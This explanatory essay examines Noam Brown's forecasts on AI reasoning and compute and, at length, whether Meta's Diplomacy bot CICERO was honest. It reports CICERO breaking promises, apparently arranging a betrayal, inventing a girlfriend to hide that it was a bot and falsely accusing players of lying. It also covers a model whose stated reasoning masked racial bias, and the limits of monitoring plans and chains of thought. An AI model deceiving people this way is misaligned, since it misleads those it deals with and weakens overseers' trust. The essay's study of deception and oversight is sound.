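Few people had expected it so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Brown's later forecasts were also too cautious. He estimated that the length of the problems models could solve, measured in a human mathematician's time, was growing about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school arithmetic to 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. If the 2025 Olympiad marks the 100-minute point, the trend reaches only 17 hours in 2026 and about 1,700 hours in 2028, roughly when he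 expected the first Millennium Prize problem to be solved.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis over function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression equals zero at a point. Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers because it corresponds to something like differentiating them.

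Alpöge had a simpler "toy" setting in which two quite different ideas could be combined, and he guided the work to the corresponding case for the primes. He and Claude imitated multiplicity there with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude proposed the chain's length, which is √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

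He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's user community certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the certification.

Brown was right about the date, but the proof is hard to use as evidence for his explanation. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the proof took. A few months before the proof, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the minimum share of the function's zeros known to obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. More thinking time, a better model or Alpöge's guidance could explain the later success.

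### When nobody can easily check the answer

Critics say that reasoning models improve only where training can reward a clearly correct answer, as in maths and code. Brown replied on Latent Space by citing Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a long report. No program can simply mark such a report right or wrong, yet Deep Research worked well, so Brown called it an existence proof that the method extends to tasks without clearly correct answers.

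That answers the claim that reasoning models work only in maths and code, but it doesn't show that they work equally well everywhere. A reader can check many of a report's statements against their sources and often tell a good report from a bad one in minutes, whereas judging whether a research programme was worth starting can take years. In 2026, Brown told No Priors that models still lacked research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions.

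Brown's 2017 prediction about novels is another test. He was more than 90 percent confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking one within ten years. With about a year and a half left, he told The Transcript Desk that the prediction wasn't looking good. He thought people could probably produce such a novel with existing models and enough scaffolding, but he gave no example.

Brown personally tests new models by having them write a poker bot. One early model's answer was that folding after putting $100 in the pot would lose him $92, and when he objected, its reply was that this was close enough. With GPT-5.2, he wrote a solver for the last betting round about five times as fast as he could have alone. By June 2026, he wouldn't have been surprised if, within a year, a model could write a complete poker solver in one go, which he described as basically his entire doctoral thesis. But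 researchers can also measure the quality of a poker solver, so even this would be little evidence of how well models do open-ended work.

### Sharpening what the model already knows

Another objection is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many, which suggests that the training had narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

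Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long to train a model and on which tasks.

Brown's argument can hold even if the objection is largely correct. Training that raises a model's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten makes an impractical search practical, even if the original model could already have found the answer.

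Chaubard put a similar challenge to Brown. He argued that a model that had seen only bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, would never discover merge sort, a much faster method, no matter how long it thought. Brown agreed about a model trained that narrowly. But he said a model with diverse pretraining has some chance of stumbling on the better method, and it is then easy to notice that the list was sorted faster. He added that a sharper sense of which directions are promising leads to such discoveries sooner. On this view, sharpening is a large part of what makes thinking time useful.

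### What would it do with $10 million?

If a model's ability depends on how much computation it gets, a single test score can mislead. Brown argued this in a 2026 essay, which he discussed on No Priors. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 in the usual table of benchmarks, and people were sceptical until they tried it. But GPT-5.4 had been thinking for much longer at maximum settings. Brown said GPT-5.5 was far ahead when both models had equal thinking time.

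A tester could let each model run until it stopped improving, but that may now take weeks. Brown proposed that developers either set a fixed budget of tokens, money or time, or plot performance against the computation used. Either method would also expose the easy trick of running an existing model five times, having a judge pick the best answer and presenting the higher score as progress.

The same problem affects safety tests. AI companies' policies require them to check a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these policies date from around ChatGPT's release, when a larger budget made little difference to what a model could do. Brown said that GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. A current model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and still more with $10 million. Yet most policies don't specify how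 much to spend on a test.

A test that stops at $100 would miss what a government could get from the same model for $10 million. The two budgets differ by a factor of 100,000, the same factor that Brown calculated for search in poker. Limiting what users can spend on one query doesn't solve this, because someone could combine many queries capped at $10 into a $1,000 effort, as Brown and Chaubard discussed.

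Expensive tests could also give early warning of dangerous abilities. Patel credited Brown as one of the first to see that heavy spending on inference shows what models will be able to do a few years later. If a dangerous ability appears only at a budget of $10 million, the model's developer has some time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap.

Testing at that level is rarely practical, since 100 test tasks at $10 million each would cost a billion dollars. Brown suggested measuring performance up to an affordable budget and projecting the curve from there. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens, at a rate testers could observe. At the prices Willison used, that many tokens cost about $5,000, so projecting to $10 million would mean extending the curve 2,000-fold. A smooth average could also hide a sudden change on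 one dangerous task. Brown called for more research on such projections, and declined to say whether companies should release models before that research is done.

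## Was CICERO honest, and what has Brown said about it?

Brown and his colleagues described CICERO as largely honest, while critics who went through its games called it an expert liar. They partly meant different things. A Diplomacy player can be honest in at least four ways:

- Their messages match the moves they are planning at that moment.
- They keep their promises when the time comes to move.
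- What they say about themselves is true.
- Their opponents know whether they are a person or a machine.

Meta's researchers put most of their effort into matching messages to plans. They gave CICERO only a weak incentive to keep promises, used a list of blocked phrases to stop it from inventing a personal life, and deliberately didn't tell opponents that it was playing.

### Teaching a model to write what it plans

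CICERO wrote each message to fit its planned moves, a method called intent conditioning. This required training examples that paired messages with the moves the sender intended, but the archive of human games showed only the orders that players finally submitted. If a player wrote "I'll stay out of Burgundy" and then invaded it, pairing that message with the invasion would teach the model to promise peace when it planned an attack.

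The researchers avoided this by labelling each message with the moves it implied, whether or not the player then made them. Brown, Dinan and colleagues describe the steps in the 2022 supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

1. They gave each turn a "lie score", based on how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores.
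2. On the remaining turns, they trained a model to predict players' orders from their conversations.
3. They gave this model each message in the archive, with the conversation up to that point, and added a line from each side confirming that it had entered the orders. The model then predicted moves as though both players had meant what they said.
4. They trained CICERO's language model to reproduce each human message from those predicted moves, the board and the conversation.

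On a small test set, the predicted moves matched the content of the message 97 percent of the time.

During a game, the planner supplied the move that CICERO intended to make that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". For the player receiving a message, the program chose whichever plausible move would help CICERO most. Moves for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so CICERO's messages about those turns didn't reflect its planner's calculations.

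### One filter for lies, another for candour

The language model sometimes wrote messages that didn't match CICERO's plan, so the researchers added a filter that discarded any message that made the planned move seem less likely. They tested it on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 65 percent of the contradictions but also discarded about a quarter of the other messages. That would leave about seven contradictions among about 760 messages, or just under 1 percent.

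Another filter removed messages that revealed too much. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce a plan to throw rock. When the choice of message mattered enough, CICERO took eight candidates, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and discarded the three worst for its planned move. If CICERO was planning an attack, a message warning the victim would tend to score badly, while a friendly message about something else could pass both filters.

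Brown was open about CICERO's deception. In November 2022, he said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out the most extreme forms because they weren't helpful. Early versions of the bot lied more and played worse. Pradeep (2022), in *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, quotes him as saying that in some situations "the bot will strategically leave out information".

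He repeated the point on 8 December 2022, when the team answered questions on Reddit through a shared account, MetaAI_Official. In an answer signed with his initials, Brown wrote that the language model was trained to write messages that honestly corresponded to its intents, and that CICERO always gave the model the move it actually intended to make. But CICERO might withhold details from a player it had decided to attack.

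### What a promise was worth

Some of Brown's colleagues made stronger claims about CICERO's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes team member Mike Lewis as saying it was "designed to never intentionally backstab". In the Reddit session, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, wrote that CICERO "lied" only by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

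Those plans could change easily, because CICERO revised them after every message and played whichever version it had at the end of the turn. When choosing among moves, it gave a small bonus to those a person was likely to make after the same conversation. The bonus was 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the probability that a person would make the move, while the expected score ran from 0 to 1.

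Suppose that people who make a certain promise are 100 times as likely to keep it as to break it. The bonus for keeping it is about 0.014, roughly a tenth of an average player's score, and CICERO would break the promise for any larger gain. Goff was right that the design didn't call for false promises, but "by accident" is too generous, because the program broke its promises whenever the gain was large enough.

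CICERO's design supported a claim of honesty only for messages about its current plan, and it offered little protection against broken deals. Outside readers sometimes missed this. *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, an early article in The Conversation, called CICERO "almost entirely honest" and contrasted it with players who go back on their deals.

Brown's favourite example also concerns CICERO's current plan. In early 2023 he told No Priors about a player who was nervous about CICERO's units near the border. CICERO replied sympathetically and promised "100%" that it would move the other way. Brown found the message "kind of scary" because it seemed so human, and he said it was true because CICERO really was planning to move the other way. But CICERO had no basis for the "100%", since the next message from anyone could have changed its plan.

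### The opponents who didn't know

The site that hosted CICERO's league games, webDiplomacy, told users only that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players. Brown defended the secrecy on the No Priors podcast, saying that people behave very differently when they know they are playing a bot. Because the Diplomacy community is small, he feared that word would spread within five games and that everyone would then ask questions designed to expose the bot. He hoped to get perhaps ten games of useful data first, and was surprised when CICERO completed all 40 undetected.

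The supplement gives a similar reason. In earlier experiments without messages, several players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. But the researchers also wanted to test how well CICERO could pass as human. That is in tension with Brown's remark to No Priors that he didn't want the games to become a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it.

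After the experiments, the team told all the participants about the AI, asked for their consent before publishing any conversations and offered them a way to contact the researchers. By then it was too late for them to consent to the experiment itself. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs at the University of Southern California, set a higher standard for persuasive AI in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). He said people should know they are dealing with an AI and that it won't lie to them, and ideally should have consented.

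CICERO's opponents did not know it was a bot, which also made its errors harder to understand. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that CICERO sometimes falsely denied having sent an earlier message. When the player pointed out that the message was still in the chat, the bot accused the player of lying. People assumed they were dealing with someone tired, drunk or trolling.

### Three examples from the games

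In *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey later published in the journal *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute Meta's claims that CICERO was honest. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, so CICERO could meet it even if every message matched its plan. But they also accuse CICERO of premeditation, which is a claim about its plans.

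CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal before making the promise.

On this account, CICERO's promise to England was worthless, and the message may not have matched its plan even when it was sent. England was misled in any case, but the order of the messages doesn't prove premeditation. CICERO could have dropped the attack while writing to England and returned to it after the next recalculation. The promise may have concerned a later turn that the planner hadn't covered, or it may have contradicted the plan and slipped past the filter, which missed about a third of contradictions in testing. Park and colleagues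 present selected messages, and deciding between these explanations would require the orders that CICERO was planning when it wrote each one.

Playing France again, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. *We need to talk about Cicero*, another LessWrong post, uses the term "strategic flexibility" for the view that CICERO changes its mind but doesn't deceive. That view fits both cases well, because although CICERO failed to keep its word, nothing shows that it was already planning to attack when it made the agreements.

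When the Russian player asked about the attack, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The language model that wrote this reply received only the planned moves, the board and the conversation, not the planner's reasons for choosing a move. It wrote something that a human player might say, and the explanation could have matched the planner's reasons only by luck.

CICERO once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The false answer helped hide that it was a machine, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may also have increased the player's trust.

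Intent conditioning could not have prevented this, because military orders don't imply anything about a girlfriend. The researchers knew the model invented personal details, which were common in the human chats it had learned from. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but such a list can't cover everything a person might make up. There is no sign that the planner chose this lie for its effect.

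### How often did it break its word?

Three striking examples can't show how common the behaviour was. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, collected data from 24 new games in which people knew they would face a bot. CICERO won 20 of them, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, CICERO would have won about 14 games.

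The researchers wrote software to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the orders that players submitted.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive than CICERO. That is true per message, but CICERO sent about twice as many messages per seat. The software detected almost the same number of broken commitments per player per game, 1.3 by CICERO and 1.4 by humans.

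The software was also unreliable. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten real cases. It looked for specific moves and checked only the previous message, so it could easily miss a false alliance built up over a long conversation, such as the one with England. The study therefore can't refute the example of the arranged betrayal, though it suggests that CICERO broke specific promises about as often as people did.

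The human players, however, marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. They were poor judges of honesty. They marked 45 of their own messages to other humans as deliberate lies, and the recipients spotted only five. Players lied in about 5 percent of their messages to CICERO, compared with 2 percent of those to other humans.

CICERO was also less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a human hadn't been planning, it persuaded the human 10.9 percent of the time, while humans persuaded other humans 21.1 percent of the time.

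Deception may not have contributed much to CICERO's victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres. This casts some doubt on the claim by Park and colleagues that repeated deception helped CICERO win the game in which it betrayed England. However, talking may matter more when CICERO plays against people than against copies of itself.

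Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, was blunter in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He called CICERO's talk "garbage" that repeated what Diplomacy players had said before and didn't reflect what the bot was doing. The low rate of broken commitments doesn't rule this out, because many Diplomacy messages contain no specific promise. In the human games the team annotated, about half of the utterances mentioned no move.

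The games also partly support Brown's reason for secrecy. He was right that people could spot the bot once they knew to look for it, and they got better at it as each game went on. But CICERO still won most of the games, so telling players about the bot would not necessarily have made it uncompetitive, though it would have made a fair comparison with human players harder.

### A plan people could read

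In the 2025 Latent Space interview, the hosts asked Brown about the safety concerns of building a persuasive bot. He said many AI safety researchers had been happy with CICERO because it was controllable. Concrete actions steered what it wrote, so people could interpret its behaviour, and researchers had told him this might be a good way to make such systems safe. His answer didn't address the examples Park and colleagues had published two years earlier.

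Controllability is an advantage, but it does not make a system honest, because a planner can steer a language model towards fraud as well as towards cooperation. Brown and his co-authors had acknowledged this in the supplement, where they wrote that similar technology could teach someone a new skill or cheat them out of money. They called for more research before anyone used it outside games.

CICERO's plan was useful for oversight because it guided the program's messages and determined its moves. Researchers could compare each message with the planned orders it was based on and measure how often the two didn't match.

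A reasoning model's chain of thought also comes before its answer, and people may be able to read it. But it is ordinary text and may not give the real reasons for the answer. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model had to predict who had committed a crime. It gave an elaborate explanation for its choice, but measurements showed that it had picked suspects by race.

On the other hand, a chain of thought can cover any subject, so it might reveal an intention to deceive that a list of military orders couldn't. CICERO's plan included nothing about girlfriends, long-term alliances or the reasons for an attack. The plan could be precise because a player's entire turn in Diplomacy fits into a few lines of orders. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model to do can't be written down so exactly in advance.
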